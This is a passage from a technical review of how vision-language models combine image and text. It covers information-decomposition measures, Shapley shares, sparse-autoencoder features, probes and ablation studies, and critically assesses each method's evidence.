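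Model size had no consistent effect either. On the two synergy-driven benchmarks, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters raised InternVL2.5's synergy share by 36.8 points and its accuracy by 7.3. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.3 points but lowered its synergy share by 6.3.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same patterns in 20 VLMs on six benchmarks, including MMMU. This makes it less likely that the first results depended on the choice of models. But the second study uses the same kind of estimator and also replaces the missing input with noise, so any bias in the estimator would appear in both.

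Fang and colleagues also used the terms to choose training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, giving more weight to examples that seemed to call for both inputs but showed little synergy, and less to examples that the text dominated. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy on MMStar, a general multimodal test, from 62.0% to 64.3%, and synergy from 1.20 to 1.36 bits. Choosing examples by how much the model's answer depended on the image reached 63.0%. The same procedure with Gemma3-12B left synergy almost unchanged and lowered MMStar accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%. Fang and colleagues caution that the joint rise in Qwen doesn't prove that synergy caused the better accuracy.

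Their main contribution suggests a way around the problem of images without questions. For models that receive video, sound and text, they condition on the text and divide only the information that the video and sound add, I(Y; V, A | T), where A is the audio, so every term is computed with a question present. On questions meant to require both video and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits unique to the video, 0.65 unique to the sound and only 0.32 of synergy. With a single image and text, the same approach leaves only I(Y; V | T), which can't be split into unique and synergistic parts.

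### Synergy in the last layer, or language

Xiu and colleagues also measured how the terms changed across the layers of several models. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to read out an answer from that layer. Synergy usually appeared in the middle to late layers, weakened near the end and then jumped in the last layer. Text-unique information built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped. They interpret the final jump in synergy as the point where the model fuses image and text.

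The jump may partly be an effect of the lens. Training adapts only the last layer's activations to the output step, so an earlier layer could contain a fused answer in a form that the lens can't read. Xiu and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because their intermediate readings were too poor.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, appear to contradict this result. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B (which Xiu and colleagues also analysed) and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of correctly answered GQA questions. In the last layer, about 82% of the information was unique to language and very little was synergistic. Information unique to the image peaked in the first layers and then declined, while information unique to language rose steeply from about layer 19.

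Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies define language differently. Xiu and colleagues remove the image or the question to trace information back to its source. Wu and colleagues compare the activations at the image positions with those at the question positions in the same layer. By the late layers, attention has copied visual information into the question positions. If the activation for the word "banana" also represents that this banana is green, the colour counts as language-unique, even though it came from the image. The 82% is therefore compatible with heavy use of the image, and Wu and colleagues describe it as vision turning into language.

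Wu and colleagues tested this account by blocking attention between the image and the question in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and total information would all increase, and all three did in two of the six kinds of question. Language-unique information also rose in both, by 7.7% in one of them, although one would expect it to fall if it had come from the image along the blocked route. They attribute the rise to compensation in later layers.

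The absolute numbers need even more caution. The summary of the paper puts synergy below 2%, but the reported values come to between 2.5% and 11% of the total, depending on the kind of question. The stated method sets redundancy to the smaller of the two single-input amounts, which should make one of the unique terms zero, yet both are positive for five of the six kinds. The totals are also very large, at 14 to 32 bits. With the formula the paper gives for two Gaussian variables,

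I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A value of 19 bits would require a correlation ρ so close to 1 that 1 − ρ² is about four in a trillion. Wu and colleagues do warn against relying on the absolute values and put more weight on the trends across layers, which were very similar in the two models.

*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third, geometric approach. It finds the main directions in which a model's image activations vary and the main directions in which its text activations vary. Image directions that align closely with the text directions count as shared, and those at right angles to them count as unique to vision. The method then estimates how much the activation at the last input position, just before the answer, reveals about the correct answer along each set of directions. To measure synergy, it makes the same estimate along the directions outside the main ones of both inputs,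 then subtracts the result for mismatched images from the result for matching ones.

Claude Opus 5 sorted the questions by the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives averages over 22 VLMs and 11 benchmarks, with each term divided by the total information in the activation.

| Type of question | Shared | Vision-unique | Text-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is sufficient | 0.18 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 2.24 |
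| Text suggests an answer | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 3.27 |
| Needs visual observation | 0.22 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 3.56 |
| Needs image and text together | 0.19 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 3.55 |

Synergy is higher for questions where the image matters, as it should be. But it is no higher for questions that need both inputs than for questions that need only visual observation, and it is still 2.24 for questions answerable from text alone. Many individual terms are larger than the total they are divided by, so they can't be shares of it, and the four terms don't add up as those of a partial information decomposition (PID) should. They are better read as separate indicators.

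Unlike the other studies, Kim and colleagues changed the model's activations and checked its answers. Strengthening the vision-unique directions raised accuracy by 9.6 points on questions that need image and text together and by 3.5 points on those answerable from text. When they used a fixed rule to choose the layer and strength, three related models called ViGoRL gained between 22 and 45 points on average, while the other 19 gained an average of 0.8. The large gains may have more to do with a fault in those three models than with how VLMs in general use vision.

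### Each input's share of the answer

A different family of measures asks how much of the output to credit to each input. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Each player gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) treats every word and image patch as a player and masks those that have not yet joined. It then adds up the absolute contributions and reports the text's share:

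text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_V)

Here Φ_T is the total for the words and Φ_V is the total for the patches. Parcalabescu and Frank found that models can rely too heavily on the image as well as on the text. In their later work on VLMs that generate answers, text contributed more than the image on every task they examined.

A share does not measure interaction, though the two are easy to confuse. The two-question example shows the difference if we treat the whole text and the whole image as two players and replace a missing input with the averages from the EMAP table. For t₁ with v₁, the score starts at the grand mean of 1. Adding the image first changes the score by −0.5, and adding it after the text changes the score by +1, so the image's contribution is the average of the two, 0.25. The text's contribution is 2.75, which gives the image a share of 8%. For t₂ with v₂, the image contributes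 1.25 and the text −1.25, so the image's share is 50%.

Yet the interaction was 1.5 in both cases. The Shapley value splits it evenly between the two inputs, so their totals don't show it separately. A model that simply adds separate image and text contributions can also have a visual share of 50%. The share can be computed for a single question without knowing the correct answer, but it depends on how the model reacts to masked words and patches, so it has all the difficulties of image ablation.

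| Measure | What stands in for a missing input | What it reports | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMAP | The average over other examples | Accuracy without interaction | Sensible scores for mismatched pairs |
| PID, Xiu and colleagues | Random noise | Synergy in the model's choice | A meaningful answer from the image alone |
| PID, Wu and colleagues | Nothing: the inputs stay complete | Synergy between image and question positions | Positions that keep the two inputs apart |
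| Geometric terms, Kim and colleagues | Mismatched images, for synergy only | Answer information along sets of directions | Directions that separate the inputs |
| MM-SHAP | Masked words and patches | Each input's share of the output | Sensible scores for masked inputs |

### Interaction without grounding, and without a concept

A model can show strong interaction between image and text and still be poorly grounded. The tennis rule, a multimodal shortcut, has 0.5 bits of synergy but still gives the wrong answer to the question about the soccer field. None of these measures shows whether the answer depended on the part of the image the question was about.

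A model can also ground its answer well in the image without any interaction between image and text. The additive model from the first section gets the colour of a single green banana from the picture, and EMAP would not change its answers. Xiu and colleagues give a more realistic example, a question about which American state a map shows. Gemma 3 favoured Vermont from the text alone and correctly chose Massachusetts with the map, yet its estimated synergy for this question was zero. Xiu and colleagues suggest that the visual evidence overrode the language prior without merging with it. The distinction between overriding and merging is hard to maintain when the image can't select an option without the question, but the map changed the answer either way.

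The scores also do not identify a concept. EMAP uses only a model's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same result even if their internal features are entirely different. LXMERT's 30-point drop shows that the model combines questions with images, but it could do so through a feature for yellow that responds to both the word and the colour, or through thousands of separate associations between particular phrases and visual patterns.

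The geometric method comes closest to a search for shared features, because it identifies directions that image and text activations have in common. But images and text can vary along the same direction for unrelated reasons. For example, a direction might separate yellow from blue patches in images and questions from statements in text. Checking which images and texts activate a direction is the only way to tell whether it represents the same content in both.

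## Features inside the models, represented and used

Researchers have looked for shared features both in VLMs and in contrastive encoders such as CLIP, which don't answer questions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching pictures and captions more similar vectors than mismatched ones. It processes the two inputs separately until the last step, which computes the similarity of their vectors. A VLM may use CLIP's image network as its encoder, as LLaVA does, but it leaves out the text network, so a shared feature in CLIP is not evidence of one in a VLM built on it.

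### Multimodal neurons

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues examined single neurons in CLIP's image network. They collected the pictures that activated each neuron most and generated others that activated it even more. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the written word "spider". Other neurons responded to a particular person, emotion or region in a similar variety of forms.

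All of these inputs were images, even the written word, which was a picture of letters, so CLIP's text network played no part. The neurons show that CLIP groups very different pictures of the same thing, but not that image input and text input share a feature. Goh and colleagues also stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP then classified the apple as an iPod. The candidate answers were the same with and without the label, so the text input alone can't explain the change. CLIP used the image, but it relied on the label rather than the apple.

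Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) extended the study of multimodal neurons to language models in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained without text. They trained only the linear layer connecting the two, using a captioning task. For nouns in the captions, they scored each neuron in GPT-J by its contribution to the word, then checked which words the neuron's output weights promote. They found neurons that respond to images of a thing and promote words for it. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons made the noun much less probable, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

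This comes closer to visual use, because the image activates the neurons and the neurons affect the caption. But Schwettmann and colleagues identified a neuron's meaning in text from the words it promotes in the output, not from the input words that activate it, so the evidence for a shared feature is incomplete. The preceding text could also have helped activate the neurons. After "a man riding a", for example, "horse" is a likely next word whatever the picture shows.

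### Sparse autoencoders on contrastive encoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so later studies mostly use sparse autoencoders. These approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and most of the zᵢ are zero for any one input.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on the final vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The first three are encoders trained to match images with text, and AIMv2 is an autoregressive model. The data were 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For each feature, they calculated a modality score:

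(mean activation on images) / (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

A feature that responds only to images scores 1, one that responds only to text scores 0, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. Weighting each feature by its average activation made the split even sharper.

They also tested whether the features depended on the autoencoder's random starting point. For SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of all activation. Across five autoencoders with different starting points, the directions of these common features had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for all features. So the common features are stable, but a rare one, such as a feature for yaks, may not reappear in another training run.

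The autoencoder may find few shared features even when the encoders represent images and text along the same directions, because it sets all but the strongest activations to zero. A feature can therefore look more specific to one modality than its direction is. Suppose that a direction for dogs scores 0.32 for photographs of dogs and 0.28 for captions about them. With a cut-off of 0.30, the feature responds only to photographs, although the direction barely distinguishes the two. To test for this, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to classify inputs as image or text. Many directions did little better than chance. But those of the most active features were generally excellent at this, and some of these features may encode little more than the overall difference between image vectors and text vectors.

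Their bridge score measures how image features and text features work together. For image feature i and text feature j, it is

Bᵢⱼ = mean(zᵢ × zⱼ) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where zᵢ comes from a photograph, zⱼ from its caption, and the mean runs over all matching pairs. The score is high if the two features are active together and point in similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, has high scores with a whole cluster of text features for related descriptions.

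The score also has a direct interpretation. The similarity between a photograph x and a caption y is their dot product, which expands to

x · y ≈ Σᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Bᵢⱼ is therefore the average amount that one pair of features adds to the similarity between a photograph and its own caption, apart from approximation error. Two linked features can serve the same function as one shared feature when the model matches images with text.

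However, a pair of features helps match images with captions only if it adds more to the similarity of matching image-caption pairs than to that of mismatched ones. Suppose an image feature is active for half of all photographs and an unrelated text feature is active for half of all captions. By chance, both are active in a quarter of the matching image-caption pairs. A perfectly matched pair of features for something that appears in 1% of photographs is active together in only 1%. With equal activations and equally similar directions, the unrelated features' bridge score is 25 times as high. Unrelated features will usually have less similar directions, but subtracting the score for shuffled captions would correct for chance more reliably.

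Text alone could not produce these links, since each score needs an activation from an image. The links could still come from things that often appear together, such as surfboards and waves, rather than from shared content. Multiplying image and text activations makes an interaction unavoidable in these encoders, as it did in the 2017 VQA classifier. The encoders also don't answer questions, so the links don't show how a VLM would use the features.

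### One concept with two directions

If "baseball" has the same direction in images and text, one feature should be enough for both. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this with CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of features whose activations were correlated across matching photographs and captions. For each pair, they measured the cosine distance between the two directions (one minus the cosine of the angle between them).

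The more strongly two features were correlated, the closer their directions tended to be. But even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher, the distances between directions were centred clearly above zero. In one CLIP example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, or about 55 degrees. For policemen, the distance was 0.50, or 60 degrees.

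Some of this distance could come from variation in autoencoder training. Papadimitriou and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of 0.08, since common features from different training runs had a similarity of 0.92. That is much less than 0.42. Rare features differed so much between runs that a large distance between a rare image feature and a rare text feature would mean little. The two studies used different autoencoders, so a better baseline would be the distance between matched features from two autoencoders trained on images alone.

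Lee and colleagues argue that the different directions explain why most features respond to only one kind of input. If the two directions for a concept have a cosine of ρ, the best single direction lies halfway between them, and using it for both loses a share

(1 − ρ) / 2

of each one's squared length. For baseball that is 0.42 / 2, or 21%. An autoencoder with enough features avoids the loss by using one for images and another for text. It will then find two single-modality features even if the model relates them perfectly well.

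They also prove that if matching images and texts have different vectors, at least one concept must have different directions in the two. The proof assumes that a vector is only a sum of concept directions. If all image vectors also contained one constant component and all text vectors another, the vectors would differ even if the concept directions were identical. The measured distances don't depend on this proof, and the autoencoders in the experiments had bias terms that could absorb a constant component.

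Other researchers have added a penalty during training that pushes matching images and texts to activate the same features. Lee and colleagues compared two such penalties with their own method, which trains the autoencoders separately and then pairs the features whose activations correlate most strongly. They trained all the autoencoders on CLIP vectors from the captioned images of CC-3M. The retrieval columns show how often the right caption or photograph from COCO ranked first using only the feature activations. The last column shows accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs.

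| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error on COCO | Photograph to caption (%) | Caption to photograph (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both inputs | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| One, with Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| One, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, not paired | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

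Without pairing, the two autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so retrieval fails. Pairing raises retrieval performance well above the other methods without changing any feature's direction. The pairs come from CC-3M but also work on COCO, so they can't just be accidents of the training data. The group-sparse penalty does slightly better on ImageNet but has the worst reconstruction.

Lee and colleagues also intervened on the features. For each of 80 objects, such as a dog, they found the text feature that best distinguished captions that mention the object from captions that don't. They then added the direction of the paired image feature to the vectors of 100 photographs without the object. This moved the vectors closer to those of photographs that contain the object, and did so more reliably than the other methods.

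This is the best evidence here of a cross-modal concept in a contrastive encoder. Lee and colleagues used text to select the feature and images to test it, so neither modality could have produced the result alone. However, the result shows two linked features with different directions rather than one shared feature. The intervention also changed which photographs were nearest, not the answer to a question. Lee and colleagues leave VLMs such as LLaVA to future work.

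### Features that respond to both inputs in VLMs

In a VLM that generates answers, image vectors and word vectors pass through the same layers of the language model, so one autoencoder can cover both. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An ordinary autoencoder treats each image patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also respond to patches of grass.

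Their structured version divides the image into regions of neighbouring patches that attend to one another. During training, one penalty discourages a feature from responding in several regions, and another encourages the patches in a region to share a small set of features. At layer 15, this raised the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The autoencoder still reproduced over 99% of the variance in the activations. But the same procedure produced the regions used in training and in this measurement, so the higher overlap mainly confirms that the penalties worked.

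Liao and colleagues report that the features also became more consistent between images and text, although the penalties applied only to image patches. They used Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the image regions that activated a feature. They then used Qwen3-30B to summarise these descriptions and the activating words separately, and to judge whether both expressed the same concept. The share of features judged to express the same concept in both rose by 4.3% at layer 5. The average gain in consistency across the four layers was 3.08%.

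These gains are small, and they depend on a language model's judgement, which may accept two vague descriptions as a match. The features that pass are reasonable candidates for shared features. But the penalties changed only the autoencoder, not the VLM, so better consistency means that the autoencoder describes the VLM's activations more clearly, not that the VLM joins vision and language any better. The study doesn't test whether the features interact or affect an answer.

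Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, counted the shared features in another VLM, LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used an existing autoencoder for layer 24 with about 131,000 features and analysed the first 5,000. A larger VLM described what each feature's five most activating images had in common, and did the same for its five most activating texts. If a feature had both descriptions, Lanza and colleagues measured how similar they were using the text networks of two contrastive encoders, CLIP and ALIGN, and called the feature multimodal if both similarities exceeded 0.8.

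Of the features that could be labelled, 2,291 were textual, 470 were visual and 132 (fewer than 5%) were multimodal. This is consistent with the results from the contrastive encoders, but the multimodal count depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 249 features with two descriptions, 223 were multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and only 23 at 0.9.

The visual and textual descriptions also weren't independent. The larger VLM was given each image's question and answer when describing the images, and was given the images when describing the texts. This made the visual descriptions fit their images much better than those of an earlier method. When CLIP scored the matches, the right description ranked in the top five for 79% of features, compared with 31% for the earlier method. But the added text may also have led the VLM to include something in a "visual" description that was only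 in the question, making it match the textual one. Lanza and colleagues did check the textual descriptions using a language model without the images, and the descriptions held up about as well as those in text-only studies.

A second problem is that Lanza and colleagues ran each image, question and answer through LLaVA-NeXT together. A feature that is active at a word may therefore be responding to visual information copied there from the image, as the information decomposition by Wu, Zhang and Zhou suggested for related models. To show that the word itself activates the feature, one would have to run the text without the image.

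Lanza and colleagues also intervened on features by asking the model for a story about a person while fixing one feature at an activation of 60, about 20 times the average. They tested one visual, one textual and one multimodal feature, each with and without an image in the prompt. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, and the changes were generally larger with an image. One feature of each kind is too few to establish a difference between kinds, and we can't infer from such an extreme activation what a feature does in ordinary use. The experiment shows that these features can affect the output, but not that changing the image would change the output through them.

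### Reading the right count from a wrong answer

Better evidence that a model uses a visual feature comes from pairs of images that differ only in the detail the question asks about. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 such pairs from VLMBias, for example an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. The question is the same for both images, so any difference in the model's activations or output must come from the picture. The paper tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, its answer stayed the same after the edit.

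A probe was trained for each layer to test whether the right count was present inside the model. The probes were small nonlinear neural networks that read a number from 1 to 9 from the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. When the Qwen models wrongly gave the familiar count for an edited image, the probe gave the right count a probability above 50% in at least one intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. These figures include only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on ordinary images.

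Zhou and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary photographs for which the VLM had answered the counting question correctly, so the probe had to learn something about number. This improves on two earlier probes. Vo and colleagues' probe, which separated four-legged from five-legged animals, could have used traces of image editing, and Zhang's encoder probe only had to detect blur.

But the right count was usually close to the familiar one, and the probe had several layers in which to produce it. The probe might also output "three" at some layer for an ostrich with two legs. Unless we know how often that happens with the original images, it is hard to tell how many of the 49.8% are real detections of the third leg.

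### When the picture affects the answer

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the edit's effect on a layer predicts its effect on the answer. Let the margin be the score for the right count in the edited image minus the score for the familiar count. For each pair of images and each layer,

u = (probe margin, edited image) − (probe margin, original image)

M = (output margin, edited image) − (output margin, original image)

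A larger u means that the edit moved the layer's activations further towards the right count, and a larger M means the same for the model's output. In the 3B model, an increase of one standard deviation in u went with an increase in M of only 0.12 when averaged over layers 12–23, but 0.88 over layers 24–35, the last third of the model. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" gave much the same result for the late layers. In the other two models, the relation between u and M became positive and stayed so from 59% and 77% of the way through the layers.

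A strong relation in the last layer is expected, because the model calculates its output directly from that layer's activations at the position the probe reads. The more useful finding is that the relation was so weak in the middle layers, where the probe could often read the right count.

A correlation also can't show that the activations cause the answer, so Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing them. They ran the 3B model, which has 36 layers numbered 0 to 35, on the original image, replaced the activations at the last prompt position in one layer with those from the edited image, and let the model finish. They also made the replacement at different points within a layer.

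| Point of exchange | Average shift towards the right count | Share of the edit's total effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of layer 27 | 0.067 | 22 |
| After attention in layer 27 | 0.227 | 75 |
| End of layer 27 | 0.223 | 74 |
| End of layer 35 | 0.301 | 100 |

The shares are based on the last row. After layer 35, only the output remains to be calculated, so an exchange there gives the model's output for the edited image. The 0.301 is therefore the whole average effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the right count against the familiar one by about 1.35. If "two" was ten times as probable as "three" for the original ostrich, it is still about 7.4 times as probable after the edit adds a leg.

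The jump in layer 27 comes from attention, which brings information from other positions into the last one. Exchanges before that step had little effect, but the model may still use visual information in earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues exchanged only the last position and left the image patch positions unchanged, so after an early exchange, later layers can still collect information from the original picture. The result shows that most of the edit's effect reaches the last position in layer 27, but not where the model first recognises the third leg.

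This is weak evidence that the model uses the image. Changing the visual evidence changed the activations, and those activations moved the output towards the right answer. But the exchange replaced everything at that position, so it didn't isolate a feature for "three", let alone one that also responds to the word. It also didn't test for cross-modal interaction, because both wordings asked for the same count. One could repeat the exchange with a question about the ostrich's colour. If the extra leg then had no effect on the model's preference for "three" over "two", its influence would depend on the question.

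Zhou and colleagues also trained a copy of the 3B model on edited images, which raised its accuracy on the problem images from 11.6% to 65.2%. Moving only the copy's middle layers into the original model raised accuracy to 24.3%, so most of the gain required changes outside those layers. The training images were recoloured, noisy or compressed versions of pictures from VLMBias itself, so the copy may have memorised some answers, and layers from two differently trained models may not work well together. The exchange of activations avoids both problems.

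### Answers that survive blur

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects had disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step, which excludes answers that changed and later returned by chance. Averaged over the benchmarks, 32.2% of answers were unchanged for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for the 7B model and 48.1% for LLaVA. The unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to the full set of questions when the images were clear.

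This doesn't show that the models ignored the clear images. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers stayed the same and 93.3% of these were correct, while accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The default answer of "no" that Lan and colleagues found on POPE could produce similar figures even in a model that uses clear images well. Its original "no" answers would stay the same, and nearly all of them would be correct, while its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%.

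Zhou and colleagues note that random guessing on a yes/no question would pass all seven steps only once in 128 times. That calculation assumes a new guess at each step, but a model that answers "no" by default doesn't make one.

The control without images is more informative. The table covers 42,078 questions. "Same" is the share of answers that match the answer for the clear image, regardless of what happened at the steps in between.

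| Model | Clear image, correct (%) | Strongest blur, correct (%) | Strongest blur, same (%) | No image, correct (%) | No image, same (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0 | 37.2 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1 | 34.1 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 54.7 | 34.8 | 53.5 | 34.2 | 46.9 |

With the strongest blur, the models did about as well as with no image at all, so the text and default answers could have produced most of the answers that stayed the same. But the blur test, like every test that only removes evidence, cannot determine how the models used the clear image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, kept saying that some cows were eating hay, while its explanation changed from what was visible to what cows generally eat as the blur increased. The benchmark's answer was grains, so the model was wrong all along, but it may have misread the clear picture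 before it fell back on general knowledge.

### Probing for answers that match without the image

*Mirage Probes* connects the two approaches by testing whether a model's activations reveal that its answer would have been the same without the image. The study labels an answer as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model responds that it can't tell. It excludes all other cases, including those where the model makes up a picture but gives a different answer.

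The main results cover Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B on VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times to keep the probe from relying on topic. Sometimes one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one for the same image. These cases form contrastive pairs, with 164 examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen. A larger set also includes unpaired answers.

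The probes read activations averaged over positions in the image, the answer or both. As a control, a simple classifier received only the words of the answer. The table gives accuracy on the three benchmarks combined, with linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer.

| Model and training data | Linear probe (%) | Words of the answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis, contrastive pairs | 72.2 | 64.9 |
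| Qwen, contrastive pairs | 61.2 | 52.2 |
| Ovis, all examples | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen, all examples | 59.0 | 72.8 |

The activations predict the label 7 to 9 points better than the words do on contrastive pairs, but worse on all examples, so the text alone could explain the activations' accuracy on the full set. The comparison is rough because the two methods didn't use exactly the same samples. The paper also claims that linear probes trained on contrastive pairs beat the words in every case, but in its results for Ovis on MedXpertQA, a probe on the outputs of one type of layer component scored 63.3% and the words scored 66.7%. Neither figure is very reliable, because that set has only 18 training examples.

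The word classifier uses only the presence of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The probes' activations also encode the meaning of the answer, so a better text classifier might close the remaining gap.

Another probe, trained on the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 91.8% accuracy for Ovis and 77.4% for Qwen on the contrastive pairs. But if the activations without the image include the model's response in that condition, they contain the refusal or repeated answer that determines the label. The high accuracy would then be weak evidence about what happens when the model has the image.

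A more serious problem with the labels, which blind baselines share, is that an answer that stays the same without the image may still have come from the image when it was present. The probe may therefore detect questions with predictable answers, or questions that the model tends to answer even without an image. *Mirage Probes* acknowledges that its labels are only a proxy and that its results are correlations. It doesn't show a shared feature or an interaction, and it doesn't test visual use.

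The study proposes that mirage-like answers have two causes. Sometimes the model answers from the text, and sometimes it forms a false image internally and answers as though it could see it. The evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. For Ovis, the question text raised the probability of the right answer on MMMU-Pro by an average factor of about 3.3, compared with a prompt that only asked "What is the answer?" On VQA-RAD, the text lowered it by about a third. Yet models still gave mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD, and the probes trained on contrastive pairs usually detected them more easily there.

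A question can make a wrong answer likely without any false image, so this doesn't establish the second cause. A more direct test would be to find features that respond to a visible sign of pneumonia in real X-rays, then check whether they activate when the X-ray is missing. If suppressing them changed the answer, the false image would be contributing to it. Without that step, an active feature might only reflect the word "pneumonia" in the question.

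## What a claim of cross-modal concepts has to show

A claim that a model has a cross-modal concept of yellow is about the model's internal features, but most evidence for or against the claim comes from the model's answers. Four inferences seem to connect the answers to the features, but each fails at a different point.

### "The model scores well, so it has cross-modal concepts"

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three VLMs 575 pictures of everyday objects and recoloured versions of them, such as a blue strawberry. They asked some questions about the colour in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and others about general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?").

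| Model | "This", original (%) | "Most", original (%) | "This", recoloured (%) | "Most", recoloured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 84.2 | 81.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 43.3 |

With the original pictures, the models scored 82–87% on both the "this" and the "most" questions. A high score on these pictures doesn't show whether a model reads the colour from the image or remembers it. The recoloured pictures make it possible to distinguish the two, and on the "this" questions the models clearly used the image. They relied on it too much on the "most" questions, often answering that most strawberries are blue.

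A test without text-only shortcuts can fix part of the inference, but even a perfect score on it would not show whether a VLM has one feature shared between images and text. Lee and colleagues found that CLIP represents baseball along one direction for images and another for text. A VLM with two linked features like these could give exactly the same answers as a VLM with one shared feature.

### "The text gives the answer away, so the model has no such concepts"

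Anyone can name the colour of an ordinary strawberry without a picture, but the same three models answered "blue" when the picture showed a blue one. So a model that could have answered from the text alone may still have used the image.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) give evidence that recalling an object's usual colour and reading its colour from a picture depend on partly different components. They showed five VLMs 469 of the recoloured pictures and asked either what colour the object was "here" or what colour it is "usually". They then switched off a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. This changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but it changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture.

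The contrast arises partly because they chose the heads by comparing the two questions. When they chose heads by comparing two images instead, switching those heads off changed 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the picture. They also used only cases where the model had answered both questions correctly, so in those cases a model that can recall the colour from its training can also read it from the image. If a model can answer a question without an image, the question can't provide evidence for a visual concept, but that doesn't make it evidence against one.

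### "The feature responds to image and word, so it drives the answer"

The description of the feature may already be wrong. Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that many features in vision transformers respond to something other than the part of the image where they are active. A feature active on a banana might depend on the fruit bowl around it. The choice of examples also affects how many features are counted as multimodal. Lanza and colleagues examined the first 1,000 features in their autoencoder and counted 19 as multimodal with one dataset and 9 with another.

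Even a correctly described feature may have no effect on the answer. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compares image-derived and text-derived directions for the same concepts. The text direction nearest to an image direction belonged to the same concept in 4% of cases at layer 13 of the model and in 67% at layer 53. Adding the text directions at the 256 image positions never made the model report seeing the concept or thinking of it, at any layer or strength, even though the match at layer 53 looks like good evidence of a shared representation. Nearby directions can have different effects depending on where they occur in the input.

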